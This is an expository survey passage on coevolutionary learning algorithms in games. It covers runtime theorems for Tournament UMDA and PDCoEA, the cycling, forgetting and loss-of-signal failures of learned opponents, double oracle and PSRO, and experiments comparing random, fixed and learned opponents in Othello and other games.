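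In Reciprocal LeadingOnes, probabilities have plenty of time to drift. The entries for level 80 have practically no influence on the results until the algorithm has learned most of the 79 levels that come after it in the game. By then, the entries may all be close to 0 or 1, some of them on the wrong side. The challenge probabilities also drift after a level is learned, because both challenges then work equally badly.

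Step 4 counteracts this. For an entry with probability p, Benford and Lehre's operator replaces the winner's move with a coin toss with probability c × p(1 − p), where c is a small constant. With c = 0.05, this happens to 1.25 per cent of winners if p is 0.5, and to 0.05 per cent if p is 0.99. If an entry has no influence on the results, this pulls p slightly towards 1/2. At p = 0.8, the pull is 0.0024 per generation, which is much less than the random step but always towards 1/2.

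The pull also acts on right answers, but it does not undo them as long as the population keeps testing them. When x is close to 1, selection raises it at a rate proportional to q, and the operator lowers it at a rate proportional to c/2. With c = 0.05, selection is stronger whenever more than 2.5 per cent of strategies challenge with a.

An algorithm of this kind is called balanced if, when the results carry no information, its table stays the same on average, and stable if its table stays near uniform. Benford and Lehre cite an earlier proof that no such algorithm can be both. Tournament UMDA is balanced, and adding the operator makes it stable instead. Stability suits games whose positions become relevant one after another, and stable algorithms can also be significantly faster on ordinary LeadingOnes.

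Drift is not always harmful. *From Understanding Genetic Drift to a Smart-Restart Mechanism for Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (2022) cites a proof that plain UMDA solves LeadingOnes in at most quadratic time at some population sizes where drift is strong. It still generally recommends settings that keep drift low.

To see the operator's effect, Benford and Lehre recorded the three probabilities at level 25 of a 50-level game, in 15 runs with the operator and 15 without, using a population of 300. In both cases the probabilities wandered at first and then moved sharply once the algorithm had learned the levels below. With the operator, they stayed nearer the middle until then, moved fairly directly to the right answers, and remained there. Without it, q could move to one of its limits after the algorithm had learned the level, and the answers then sometimes got worse again, which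 delayed progress on the remaining levels.

### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 5.2 covers Tournament UMDA on Reciprocal LeadingOnes with n levels, with a floor of γ = 1/(100n) and a constant c between 0 and 1/600. The population size must be at least

μ = (K + 4) × 10⁵ × n log n / c²,

where log is the natural logarithm and K is any positive constant. For all sufficiently large n, the algorithm then needs at least n² log n games and at most μn log² n games to find an optimal strategy, with a probability of at least 1 − 1/n^K. At the smallest permitted population, the upper bound is a constant times n² log³ n.

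The proof of the upper bound takes the levels one at a time, starting at the end of the game. For each level, it must show that the point (q, x, y) travels from anywhere in its cube to the region where the level counts as learned. The formulas for the average change describe smooth curves that lead there, but the actual point moves randomly and follows no single curve. Benford and Lehre lay a chain of boxes along the curves and prove that, from any point in one box, the process almost certainly reaches the next within a number of generations proportional to log² n. They use boxes because the standard technique requires combining the three numbers into one measure of distance from the goal and showing that it shrinks, and they could not find a suitable measure.

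Eight such steps complete a level:

- Both right answers become reasonably common, and one of them becomes nearly universal.
- The challenge that exposes the weaker answer spreads, and that answer improves as well.
- The challenges become more even again. The answer that had gone untested may have slipped in the meantime, and it recovers.

Learned levels stay learned while the algorithm works on the others, again with high probability. When all n levels are learned, the strategies in the population average at most 0.04 wrong answers each. Since each strategy has a whole number of wrong answers, at least one has none and is therefore optimal.

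The lower bound comes from a limit on how fast learning can move up the levels. Far above the learned levels, the results carry almost no information about which answers are right, so one generation can make only a limited number of new levels learnable. With c = 1/600, the proof allows 47 levels, so the algorithm needs at least n/94 generations. Each generation uses at least μ games, which gives a total of at least n² log n. This argument does not apply to smaller populations.

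The constants make the guarantee useless as a practical estimate. For n = 100, K = 2 and the largest permitted c, 1/600, the population must contain about 100 trillion strategies. The upper bound is then about 2 × 10^17 games, which would take nearly seven years at a billion games a second. The n² log n lower bound is 46,000 games, far fewer than a single generation requires. The two bounds therefore grow at the same rate but are too far apart to estimate the actual number of games.

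For the same reason, the two theorems separate coevolution from random opponents only when n is large. With K = 2, the guaranteed upper limit for Tournament UMDA falls below the 2^(n/8) games that random opponents require once n reaches about 509. With the stronger 2^(n/4) lower bound, this happens at about n = 244. The theorem also holds only above some n that it does not specify, so the guarantees could cross at a higher n. The theorems show that the gap must eventually open and then keep growing, but for games of moderate size the evidence has to come from experiments.

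### The earlier bound for all impartial games

Benford and Lehre had already proved a weaker bound for a much larger class, the impartial games, in which both players have the same legal moves in every position. They showed that Tournament UMDA without the diversity operator finds an optimal strategy for any such game with high probability within n^O(s) games, where n is the number of positions and the exponent is at most proportional to s, a quantity that depends on the game.

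The switchability of a position is the smallest number of moves that must be prescribed in a single game to guarantee that play passes through it, and the game's switchability, s, is the largest value over all positions. In Subtraction Nim, where players remove 1 or 2 objects, s is 1. For example, every game will pass through a heap of 50 if whoever faces a heap of 51 takes 1, because the heap cannot skip both 51 and 50. Other games may require several prescribed moves in the same game.

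The algorithm can learn the right move in a position only if its games visit that position. The floor guarantees each prescribed move a probability of at least γ, so the games visit each position with a probability of at least γ^s. If s is large, visits to some positions may be extremely rare. The full bound is (20Δn)^(2+3s) × log² n times a constant that grows slowly with s, where Δ is the largest number of legal moves in any position.

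Benford and Lehre apply it to four well-known games. In Silver Dollar, players slide coins to the left along a strip, without passing or landing on another coin. In Turning Turtles, a player turns one coin in a row from heads to tails and may then flip one more coin to its left. In Chomp, a player removes a square from a board together with everything above it and to its right, and whoever takes the bottom-left square loses.

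| Game | Switchability | Bound on the number of games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subtraction Nim, removing up to k | at most 1 | (kn)⁵ log² n |
| Silver Dollar with k coins | at most k | n^(5 + 3k + 2/k) log² n |
| Turning Turtles | at most log₂ n | n^(C log n) |
| Chomp on a square board | of order log n | n^(C log n) |

The table omits constant factors, and C is a constant. The bounds for Subtraction Nim and for Silver Dollar with a fixed number of coins are polynomial. The other two are quasipolynomial, meaning they grow faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than an exponential.

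The estimates of s for Silver Dollar, Turning Turtles and Chomp use the fact that if players can reach a position from the start in m moves, then prescribing m moves is enough to force it. In Silver Dollar with k coins, any arrangement is at most k moves from the start.

These bounds are far from tight. For Silver Dollar with four coins on nine squares, which has 126 positions, the formula gives more than 10^36 games even without its constant, while the algorithm needed about 165,000 games in the experiments described below. This is partly because the proof assumes the worst case, in which the moves leading to an important position always have the lowest permitted probability. Benford and Lehre expected opponents to steer the game towards positions that the population plays badly, and thought that analysing this feedback would give better bounds.

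The theorem about Reciprocal LeadingOnes confirms that expectation for one game. The game has a switchability of 1, so the general result gives a bound proportional to n⁵ log² n. Tracking the three probabilities at each level lowers the bound to n² log³ n. At n = 200, the new bound is smaller by a factor of about 1.5 million, ignoring constants.

It is unclear how far the proof method extends to other games. Benford and Lehre say that the proof carries over easily to versions of the game with more than two moves per turn, and that nothing in the approach limits it to this game. But the proof is long and technical even though Reciprocal LeadingOnes repeats the same small structure n times, so that analyzing one level covers them all. They think that a similar proof for games with a more varied structure may be impractical.

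Learning also doesn't always have to work backwards from the end of the game. On an m × m board, Chomp has an optimal strategy that specifies moves in only about m² positions, although the total number of positions grows almost as fast as 4^m. A learner might find this strategy without working out the rest of the game, and the general bound doesn't account for this possibility.

### Experiments on six games

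Benford and Lehre tested nine algorithms on six games. Two were versions of Tournament UMDA, one with c = 0, which switches off the diversity operator, and one with c = 0.05. Five came from earlier work on games such as backgammon, draughts, Othello and Nim, and two from theoretical research on coevolution. For each algorithm and game, they tried population sizes between 100 and 10,000, with 100 runs each, and reported the size with the lowest average runtime. A run ended when the population contained an optimal strategy or after 100 million games.

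All six games were small, with 64 to 629 positions, but most of the algorithms needed millions of games, and some reached the limit without finding an optimal strategy. Tournament UMDA was the fastest on every game, in both versions. This table gives the average number of games it needed.

| Game | Positions | c = 0 | c = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subtraction Nim, heap of 100 | 101 | 26,000 | 24,000 |
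| Reciprocal LeadingOnes, 50 levels | 201 | 106,000 | 55,300 |
| Turning Turtles, 6 coins | 64 | 109,000 | 57,600 |
| Silver Dollar, 4 coins on 9 squares | 126 | 165,000 | 134,000 |
| Chomp, 5 × 5 | 252 | 13,800 | 6,200 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 629 | 648,000 | 313,000 |

(In tic-tac-toe, where neither side can force a win, a draw counted as a win for the second player.)

The operator gave a statistically significant improvement on all six games. It roughly halved the number of games played on four of them, but reduced it by only 8 per cent on Subtraction Nim and 19 per cent on Silver Dollar. The result for Subtraction Nim is striking, because with a heap of this size a random opponent almost never punishes a single early mistake.

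The averages somewhat overstate how well all the algorithms would do on a new game, because the experimenters chose the best population size after seeing the results. The experiments also do not test Theorem 5.2, because they used c = 0.05, which is 30 times the largest value the theorem allows, and populations of at most 10,000, when the theorem requires 100 trillion. They show that the algorithm works well in conditions the theorem does not cover.

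Benford and Lehre measured how the runtime on Reciprocal LeadingOnes grows with the number of levels. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, a polynomial runtime gives a nearly straight line whose slope is the power of n. For c = 0 the slope was 2.136, close to the n² in the theorem. For c = 0.05 it was 1.543, which doesn't contradict the lower bound of n² log n because that bound assumes a much larger population. They suggest that with populations of about √n the runtime might grow more slowly than n², and leave the proof as an open problem.

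At 200 levels, the fitted lines give about 1.8 million games for Tournament UMDA without the operator (c = 0) and about 490,000 with it (c = 0.05). The lower bound for random opponents at that size is 2^25 games, or about 34 million, which is 19 times the first figure and 68 times the second.

The real gap is probably far wider, since 2^(n/8) is only a proven lower bound. At 400 levels that bound is about 1.1 quadrillion games, while Tournament UMDA would need about 1.4 million if the fitted line for c = 0.05 continued that far.

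## When learned opponents also fail: cycling, forgetting and too little variety

Tournament UMDA finds an optimal strategy for Reciprocal LeadingOnes because its opponents improve along with the learner and keep testing it on both challenges. Many other ways of training against learned opponents lack one of these properties. They can cycle through strategies, lose a good strategy after finding it, or play many games that give no useful information. Researchers have proved that several of them have exponential runtimes, as training against random opponents does.

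### Cycling

Lehre studied coevolution on a game called Bilinear. One player chooses a string x of n digits, each 0 or 1, and the other chooses a string y of the same length. Only the number of 1s matters. Write X and Y for the number of 1s in each string. Two constants between 0 and 1 set a target of βn for X and αn for Y. Leaving out a constant that affects neither player's choices, the first player receives

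(X − βn) × (Y − αn)

and the second player loses the same amount. So the first player gains when both strings are above their targets or both are below, and the second gains when one is above and the other below. One player wants to match and the other wants to avoid a match.

Suppose n = 100, both targets are 50, and both strings start with 60 ones. The first player receives 100 points. The second player then drops to 40, and the first player loses 100 points. The first player also drops to 40 and receives 100 points again, so the second player returns to 60, and the first player follows. Each change was a good reply to the opponent at that moment, but after four changes the players are back where they started, which is called cycling. The first player's safe choice is 50 ones, which gives 0 points whatever the opponent does, but on each of its turns in the cycle it scores more by matching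 the second player.

Lehre's algorithm, PDCoEA, keeps a population of λ strings for each player. It builds each new pair of strings in three steps:

1. Draw two pairs at random, each with one x and one y.
2. Keep the first pair if it dominates the second. Otherwise keep the second.
3. Flip each digit of the kept pair with probability χ/n.

A pair (x₁, y₁) dominates (x₂, y₂) if x₁ does at least as well against y₁ as x₂ would, and y₁ does at least as well against x₁ as y₂ would. Even this relation is circular on Bilinear, where four pairs can each dominate the next, with the last dominating the first.

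Despite this, Lehre proves that PDCoEA comes close to the solution in polynomial time for some versions of the game. The population must have at least 2,000 ln n strings per player, and χ must be below about 0.012, so at most about one copy in 80 changes. With constant probability, the algorithm then needs at most on the order of λ³n new pairs, or n log³ n with the smallest permitted population.

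The proof covers only games in which Y's target number of 1s is above 80 per cent of the digits and X's is close to 0. Both populations start with about half 1s, so X is above its target and Y is below. At first, y strings do better with fewer 1s, so they move away from their target. The x strings also lose 1s, and once enough of them are below their own target, y strings do better with more 1s and rise to their target. Lehre regards the narrow range of targets as a limit of the analysis, because in experiments PDCoEA with suitable settings found the exact solution for any pair of targets.

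### The mutation threshold

The same algorithm fails on almost any game if mutation is too strong. Lehre proves that PDCoEA needs exponential time with overwhelming probability if the mutation parameter χ is a constant above ln 2 (about 0.69) and the population is of polynomial size. The only exceptions are games in which both players have exponentially many acceptable solutions.

This happens because steps 1 and 2 select any given string at most twice per generation on average, however good it is. Each copy stays unmutated with probability about e^(−χ), so the best string in the population leaves on average at most about 2e^(−χ) exact copies of itself, which is below 1 when χ exceeds ln 2. With χ = 0.5, this limit is 1.21, and a good string can spread. With χ = 1, a common setting in evolutionary algorithms, it is 0.74, and after 20 generations the expected number of exact copies is about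 0.002.

This leaves a wide gap between the mutation rates at which Lehre's proof guarantees success (below 0.012) and those at which failure is certain (above 0.69). Benford and Lehre narrowed the gap for the related question of how weak mutation must be for populations to keep an equilibrium they have already reached. They considered games with a single strict equilibrium, where a player who changes strategy alone does worse. Suppose three quarters of each population hold the equilibrium strategy. If mutation leaves a pair unchanged more than 79 per cent of the time (χ below about 0.118), PDCoEA almost certainly keeps at least this share of equilibrium pairs for a time exponential in the population size. If mutation leaves a pair unchanged less than 25 per cent of the time (χ above ln 2, or about 0.69), PDCoEA loses the equilibrium on every game with a single solution.

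Between these limits, the outcome depends on the game. Benford and Lehre ran PDCoEA with populations of 10,000 on three games. The mutation rate at which it began to lose the equilibrium differed between games but always fell within the proven limits. They also mention that a version of PDCoEA that evolves its own mutation rate settled just below the threshold without being given its value.

### Forgetting, and what an archive changes

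Forgetting is the loss of a counterstrategy after opponents stop testing it. In Reciprocal LeadingOnes, this can happen to the answer to challenge a while all opponents challenge with b. If every member of the population starts with the right answer and copying changes it 1 per cent of the time, the share that still has it falls to about 68 per cent after 50 generations and 57 per cent after 100. An opponent that brings a back will then beat many players whose ancestors knew the answer. (Even strong Go programs trained by self-play have had weaknesses that their own training games did not correct.)

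*Runtime Analysis of a Co-Evolutionary Algorithm* (Hevia Fajardo, Lehre and Lin, 2023) analyses a very simple algorithm that finds the solution of Bilinear and then loses it. The algorithm keeps one x and one y, flips one digit in one of them, and keeps the new pair if it dominates the old one. The paper slightly modifies the payoffs to make the proof possible and sets both targets within a constant times √n of n/2.

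The algorithm reaches the solution in an expected number of steps at most proportional to n^1.5. Mutation brings the pair closer to the solution. A string with more 1s than 0s is more likely to lose a 1 than to gain one, so the number of 1s in each string tends towards n/2, which is close to the targets. The game results contribute little, because they only drive the pair round the cycle. This version of the game is the easiest for such an algorithm.

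Once the pair reaches the solution, it leaves on the next step, because changing one digit there doesn't change the payoff and the algorithm accepts the change. Within an expected number of steps proportional to n, the pair is again at a distance of order √n from the solution.

Hevia Fajardo and colleagues measure regret, which is how far the worst-case result of the current x falls short of the best achievable one. If x is d digits away from its target, its regret is about dn/2. With n = 1,000 and d = 30, that is 15,000 points. Over T steps, total regret grows in proportion to T × n^1.5, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the average regret per step does not shrink however long the algorithm runs.

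An archive fixes this by keeping the solution once the algorithm finds it. The algorithm adds a new pair to the archive if it dominates every pair already there, and removes any stored pair that does not dominate the new one. The solution dominates every other pair, so it never leaves the archive. If regret is measured on the best pair in the archive, the expected total is at most proportional to n^3.5 for any T, because the algorithm takes about n^1.5 steps to find the solution, with regret of at most order n² in each, and has no regret afterwards. Ignoring constants, the archive gives lower total regret after about n² steps.

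The archive does not make the search faster. Until the algorithm finds the solution, the archive holds at most one pair, because each new pair replaces the last, so it goes through the same cycle. The archive also works only if some pair dominates all the others. Rock-paper-scissors has no such pair, since every throw loses to another, so the archive would never settle.

A large population can serve the same purpose as an archive. Benford and Lehre prove a bound on the long-run average regret of a coevolutionary algorithm that quickly reaches the equilibrium from any starting point and reliably keeps it. The regret is at most the expected time to reach the equilibrium multiplied by a factor that shrinks exponentially with the population size.

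How the algorithm scores candidates also matters. Hevia Fajardo and colleagues describe an earlier proof about an algorithm that tries several mutated candidates at once on another version of Bilinear. The algorithm was inefficient when it scored candidates by their average result against the opponents, but efficient when it used their worst result.

### Loss of signal

Loss of signal can also happen with learned opponents. If one side gets too far ahead of the other, a learner's games have the same result whether or not it improves.

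The game Diagonal is a simple example of this. Lehre and Lin based it on a 1990 experiment by Daniel Hillis, who evolved sorting networks (fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order) against test lists that evolved to make them fail. In Diagonal, x is a design and y is a test, both strings of n digits that are each 0 or 1. The design passes if it has at least as many 1s as the test. The optimal strategy for each side is all 1s.

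If ten tests have 55, 56 and so on up to 64 ones, a design with 60 ones passes six of them and a design with 61 passes seven. If all ten tests have 80 ones, both designs fail every test, and if all ten have 40, both pass every test. Tests are more likely to show which design is better when they are close to the designs' level and differ from one another.

*Towards Runtime Analysis of Population-Based Co-evolutionary Algorithms on Sparse Binary Zero-Sum Games* (Lehre and Lin, 2025) shows that the algorithm that solved Bilinear with a single pair fails on Diagonal, where its runtime is exponential in n with overwhelming probability. The same is true if the algorithm flips each digit independently, with at most one flip per string on average, instead of flipping a single digit per step.

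With n = 100, suppose the design has 70 ones and the test has 60. Every one-digit change to either string leaves the design passing, so the algorithm accepts all of them, good or bad. Both strings then change at random, which tends to move them back towards 50 ones. In a string with 90 ones, for example, a random flip removes a 1 nine times out of ten. Selection does act when the two strings have almost the same number of ones, but too weakly to overcome this tendency.

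With λ strings on each side, PDCoEA finds the solution in polynomial time under certain conditions. Lehre and Lin's bound on the number of new pairs is proportional to λn(λ² + n²). It requires λ to be at least a constant times log n and the mutation rate to be sufficiently low. The proof also assumes that all strings start with exactly n/2 ones and that a constant share of the tests stays at the population's current level. The case where the second assumption fails is an open problem.

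In experiments with 100 runs per setting, the lowest average was about 120,000 evaluations for n = 100 and 2.7 million for n = 1,000, both at χ = 0.3. The algorithm became inefficient above χ = 0.5, somewhat below the threshold of 0.69 at which Lehre's theorem applies. Good results required populations of at least 0.4n for n = 100 and 0.2n for the larger sizes.

These results leave open how much variety is enough. Lehre and Lin cite their earlier proof that an algorithm can get close to the solution of Diagonal in polynomial time if it keeps one string per side but tries many mutated copies of it in each generation. So the variety may come from new candidates as well as from a stored population. Benford and Lehre found a similar difference between algorithms in *Runtime Analysis of Coevolutionary Algorithms on a Class of Symmetric Zero-Sum Games* (2024). On the games they studied, a broad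 class of algorithms that keep only one individual needs more than polynomial time, while a coevolutionary version of UMDA finds the unique equilibrium after playing about n log² n games with high probability.

### Best responses to earlier opponents

Instead of relying on a population to stay varied, one can store every strategy found so far and train against a mixture of them. The double oracle algorithm does this as follows:

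1. Start with a small collection of strategies for each player.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of the restricted game, in which the players may use only strategies from the collection.
3. For each player, find a best response to the opponent's part of this equilibrium, choosing from all strategies of the full game.
4. Stop if neither best response gains anything. Otherwise add them to the collection and return to step 2.

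If both players in rock-paper-scissors start with only rock, the best response is paper. When only rock and paper are available, both players choose paper, so the next best response is scissors. With all three available, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no response gains anything. A learner that trained only against its latest opponent would cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever.

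The algorithm adds at least one new strategy in every round, so in a finite game it must eventually reach an equilibrium. But it may first have to add an enormous number of strategies. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) proves exponential lower bounds on this number for extensive-form games, in which players move in sequence through a tree of positions, as in poker. It also proves them for partially observable stochastic games, in which the situation changes from step to step and the players see only part of it. The results depend on which equilibrium or best response the algorithm picks when several are equally good.

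Lehre and Lin point out that the bigger-number game, one of Zhang and Sandholm's examples, is a variant of Diagonal. Suppose each player names a whole number from 0 to 2^n − 1, and the bigger number wins. Choosing a number takes only n yes-or-no decisions, one for each binary digit. If both players start with 0, every other number is a best response because it wins. An algorithm that happens to pick the biggest number finishes immediately, but one that picks 1, then 2, then 3, and so on needs 2^n − 1 rounds, which is about 1.1 trillion for n = 40.

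A small change to the rules makes the slow route unavoidable. Suppose a win scores 1 point minus a tiny deduction that grows with the margin, so that even the widest win scores more than 0.99. The biggest number is still the only optimal strategy. But against any mixture of numbers up to k, k + 1 scores higher than any bigger number, because they all win every game and k + 1 wins by the smallest margin. Each best response therefore raises the highest number in the collection by at most 1. Until the collection includes the biggest number, an opponent can still win every game against it.

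Nobody can compute exact best responses in large games, so Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO) uses the same loop but approximates each best response with a neural network trained by trial and error. Researchers have tried several rules for choosing the mixture in step 2, including using the equilibrium of the restricted game and weighting all stored strategies equally.

No such rule is safe in the worst case if it uses only the results of games between stored strategies, according to Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*. Assuming exact best responses, they take any such rule, any starting strategy and any number N, and construct a game with N strategies on which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add all N strategies first. The rule ignores strategies that aren't stored, so they can design the rest of the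 game to make each new best response nearly useless.

The same construction can give games that are easy for a better-informed rule. If the equilibrium mixes S strategies, a rule designed with knowledge of the full game needs at most S + 2 rounds. Such a rule is impractical for large games, but it suggested an improvement, which they call Global PSRO. It measures a collection by its population exploitability: the amount an opponent from the full game could still gain against the best mixture that the collection allows. In each round it

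- chooses several mixtures of the stored strategies, one by a standard rule and the others at random,
- trains a response to each,
- estimates the population exploitability that would result from adding each response, and
- adds the response with the lowest estimate, along with the strongest opponent found while making that estimate.

On a family of games where the ordinary rules fail, the expected number of added strategies falls to about 2 + 2S when the number of mixtures is large. But Global PSRO would not help in the bigger-number game with deductions. All its candidates are best responses to mixtures of stored strategies, so it too would have to move up one number at a time.

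Zhang and colleagues also compared the methods on Goofspiel, a bidding game, with 13 cards per player. The table gives the estimated population exploitability (lower is better) after equal numbers of training steps, averaged over four runs.

| Method | 19 million steps | 77 million | 154 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
| PSRO, equilibrium mixture | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
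| PSRO, equal weights | 0.500 | 0.277 | 0.230 |
| Equilibrium mixture, with a reward for variety | 0.670 | 0.335 | 0.211 |
| Equal weights, with a reward for variety | 0.554 | 0.281 | 0.149 |

The reward for variety pushes each new strategy to differ from the stored ones. It improved the final result when all strategies had equal weight but not with the equilibrium mixture, so being different was not reliably useful in itself. In tests on smaller games, Global PSRO lost much of its advantage when it picked one of its candidates at random instead of by estimated exploitability. In Kuhn poker, which has only three cards, ordinary PSRO did as well as Global PSRO or slightly better, since a small collection of strategies already covers most of the game.

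### Self-play with built-in exploration

Another remedy is to make the players seek out moves they have rarely tried. In 2020, Yu Bai and Chi Jin proved in *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* that this kind of self-play can have guarantees. Their main algorithm keeps an upper and a lower estimate of the value of every move in every position. The two estimates are far apart for rarely tried moves, and each player acts on the one more favourable to itself. An untested move therefore looks attractive until there is evidence against it, even if the opponents aren't good enough to make it matter.

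After T steps, the total regret against an opponent who exploits every weakness grows only like √T, so the average regret tends towards 0. The factor in front of √T is polynomial in the number of positions, the number of moves and the length of the game. Bai and Jin give a second algorithm whose regret grows faster, like T^(2/3), but which always runs in polynomial time.

Reciprocal LeadingOnes has 4n + 1 positions, so a guarantee of this form is polynomial in n. It is consistent with the exponential lower bound for random opponents because Bai and Jin's learner sees the positions it passes through, not only the result. But the learner must visit each position and keep separate records for it, which is impossible in chess or Go.

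Learning requires far more resources if the learner keeps records for whole strategies instead of positions. *Randomised Optimism via Competitive Co-Evolution for Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Lin, 2025) analyses an algorithm for games with m strategies per player, where each player sees only the strategies chosen and a noisy payoff. The algorithm estimates the payoff for every pair of strategies and adds a random bonus, which is larger for pairs tried less often. In each round it solves an optimisation problem over all m strategies to find the best mixture, and keeps the new mixture only if it beats the previous one on the current estimates. Its total regret after T rounds is at most proportional to m√T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

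This is polynomial in m, but m is usually exponential. Reciprocal LeadingOnes with ten levels has 41 positions and 2^30 strategies. Payoffs in Lin's theorem lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is uninformative until T exceeds m², here more than 10^18 rounds. Benford and Lehre say they study coevolution because methods with regret guarantees usually work over the whole list of strategies, which is often too long to store. PDCoEA stores only its two populations, but its polynomial bounds have so far been proved game by game.

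## Experiments with random, fixed and learned opponents in games

Nobody has proved comparable runtime bounds for games such as Othello or Go, so the evidence for these games comes from experiments. In some of them, training against random opponents works better than one might expect from the theorem about Reciprocal LeadingOnes.

### Random opponents in Othello

In 2012, Chong and colleagues reported that evolution against random opponents produced better Othello players than coevolution did. Jaśkowski and colleagues were surprised that such a simple method could win, and they tested five training methods to find out why. The methods differed only in where the opponents came from. They ran each method 120 times, and each run evolved 50 players for 200 generations of 5,000 games each.

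Two of the methods kept the opponents in a separate population. An opponent scored points by beating some learners and losing to others, so selection favoured opponents that showed which learners were better. It scored more for separating two learners if few other opponents did so.

The table gives each method's average result against random opponents and its score in a tournament among the final players of all five methods.

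| Opponents during training | Against random opponents | In the tournament |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random only | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| Separate population, plus random | 86.4% | 51.3% |
| Same population, plus random | 83.6% | 54.9% |
| Same population only | 80.3% | 50.0% |
| Separate population only | 80.0% | 46.2% |

Adding random opponents improved both kinds of coevolution on both measures. Players trained against both their own population and random opponents won the tournament, although they scored almost three points less than the leaders against random opponents.

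Jaśkowski and colleagues explained the difference with what they call a performance profile, which shows how a player does against opponents of each level of strength. They built it as follows:

1. Generate 500,000 random opponents.
2. Let each of them play 2,000 games against other random players, and use its average result as a measure of its strength.
3. Sort the opponents by strength into 100 groups.
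4. Let the player under test play the opponents in each group, and plot its average result against their strength.

The first two steps took a billion games, but other researchers can reuse the sorted opponents.

Players trained only against random opponents scored about 90 per cent against opponents with a strength of 40 per cent, as good as any other method. Their scores fell faster against stronger opponents than those of players that had also trained against learned opponents. At a strength of about 68 per cent, they no longer did better than the eventual tournament winners, and the trend suggests that they would do worse than the winners against anything stronger. Random opponents are rarely that strong, so this weakness hardly affects the average.

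None of the 500,000 random opponents had a strength above 80 per cent, while the evolved players averaged between 80 and 86 per cent. A player that trains only against random opponents therefore almost never meets anyone as good as the players in the tournament. The profile has the same limitation, so Jaśkowski and colleagues had to extrapolate it to explain the tournament results.

The margins are modest, with the tournament winners taking 56 per cent of the points in their direct match against the players trained only on random opponents. It is also unclear why random opponents help coevolution, since most are too weak to challenge a player that has evolved for many generations. Jaśkowski and colleagues speculate that random opponents prevent forgetting.

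Evolution against random opponents had no exponential difficulty in these Othello experiments, probably because of how the players represent a strategy. Each player uses all of its 64 weights to judge every position, so a bad weight affects many moves in every game. Even after a million games, the best players still lost about 14 per cent of the points to random opponents, which left plenty of losses to learn from. By contrast, a learner in Reciprocal LeadingOnes with 20 levels right loses one game in two million. Jaśkowski and colleagues expected that a richer way of representing Othello strategies could bring players close to 100 per cent against all random opponents, and that the players' profiles would then no longer distinguish the methods.

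### Replacing one side with a random opponent

Many experiments that compare learned opponents with random ones also change something else. Hill (2025), in *Co-Evolving Complexity*, made a cleaner comparison in a small simulation by training each side in turn against a random opponent.

Four defenders move sideways at the bottom of a board with 10 lanes. An attacker at the top spends energy to create units, choosing each unit's lane, health, speed, damage and other properties. The units then move down the board. The game ends when a unit reaches the bottom or a defender dies, so the defenders try to last as long as possible. Small neural networks control both sides and learn by trial and error.

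Hill counted four tactics:

- **Spreading:** no two defenders share a lane for at least five steps.
- **Focusing:** at least three defenders share a lane for at least two steps.
- **Flanking:** the attacker creates units at both edges of the board within two steps.
- **Tandem:** the attacker creates a unit directly behind one from the step before, so that a sturdy unit can shield a dangerous one.

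The table gives the percentage of games in which each tactic occurred after 500 training games, averaged over 100 training runs.

| Training | Game length (steps) | Spreading | Focusing | Flanking | Tandem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, both sides random | 19 | 0.8% | 0.5% | 10.3% | 6.7% |
| Both sides together | 83 | 92.6% | 81.4% | 94.0% | 98.2% |
| Defenders against a random attacker | 216 | 13.2% | 9.3% | | |
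| Attacker against random defenders | 14 | | | 13.7% | 21.2% |

The defenders trained against a random attacker lasted longest, but they faced the weakest attacker, so this doesn't show that they were the best defenders. They survived without using the tactics. Longer games give a tactic more opportunities to occur by chance, so rates are a better comparison than totals. Per thousand steps, these defenders spread out about 0.9 times, compared with 0.5 for untrained defenders and 43 for those trained against a learning attacker.

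The attacker's results are similar. Random defenders resisted so little that the attacker could beat them in 14 steps with simple units, which gave it little incentive to learn anything more elaborate.

Hill concludes that mutual adaptation produces the tactics, and the counts support this for the four tactics counted. But Hill had noticed these tactics in the jointly trained players, so counting them favours joint training. The experiment also doesn't test defenders trained against a random attacker by having them play a learned one, which would be the most informative test. Without it, one can't tell how much the missing tactics would have hurt their play. The training was also very short, at 500 games on an ordinary laptop, and the players might have learned more from more games against random opponents.

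### One fixed opponent in Othello

Szubert, Jaśkowski and Krawiec (2013), in *On Scalability, Generalization, and Hybridization of Coevolutionary Learning*, measured how well training against one fixed opponent prepares an Othello player for others. Their players were more powerful than the ones above, with tables that gave a value to each arrangement of pieces on small groups of squares instead of one weight per square. The largest had 8,748 adjustable numbers.

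The fixed opponent was a simple Othello player with weights set by hand. An online ranking called the Othello League also used it to rate the programs that people submitted. Szubert and colleagues compared five ways of training, each with 3 million games and 24 runs:

- evolution, with scores from games against the fixed opponent
- coevolution, with scores from games within the population
- self-play with temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the value of each position towards the value of the next one
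- evolution against the fixed opponent combined with temporal-difference learning
- coevolution combined with temporal-difference learning

With the largest tables, evolution against the fixed opponent plus temporal-difference learning scored about 80 per cent against that opponent. Coevolution plus temporal-difference learning, temporal-difference learning alone and evolution alone each scored between 65 and 70 per cent. One player from the highest-scoring method reached 87.1 per cent and took first place in the Othello League.

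The ranking of the methods changed when the players met opponents they had not trained against. Coevolution plus temporal-difference learning won a tournament among the five methods. Evolution against the fixed opponent alone won about 10 per cent of its games, though it had done as well as the winner against that opponent. When Szubert and colleagues entered their players in tournaments against 14 of the best programs from the Othello League, coevolution plus temporal-difference learning scored 5 to 10 percentage points more than the method that had produced the league's new leader.

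The experimenters had made the fixed opponent play some random moves so that it would be less predictable. This was evidently not enough. The random moves led to new positions, but the opponent still evaluated all of them with the same weights.

In the method that combined evolution against the fixed opponent with temporal-difference learning, the population played 2,500 games against that opponent and 5,000 games of self-play in each generation. Results against the fixed opponent determined only which players survived, but that was enough to make the players specialise. The self-play probably explains why they did much better in the tournament than players that evolved against the fixed opponent alone.

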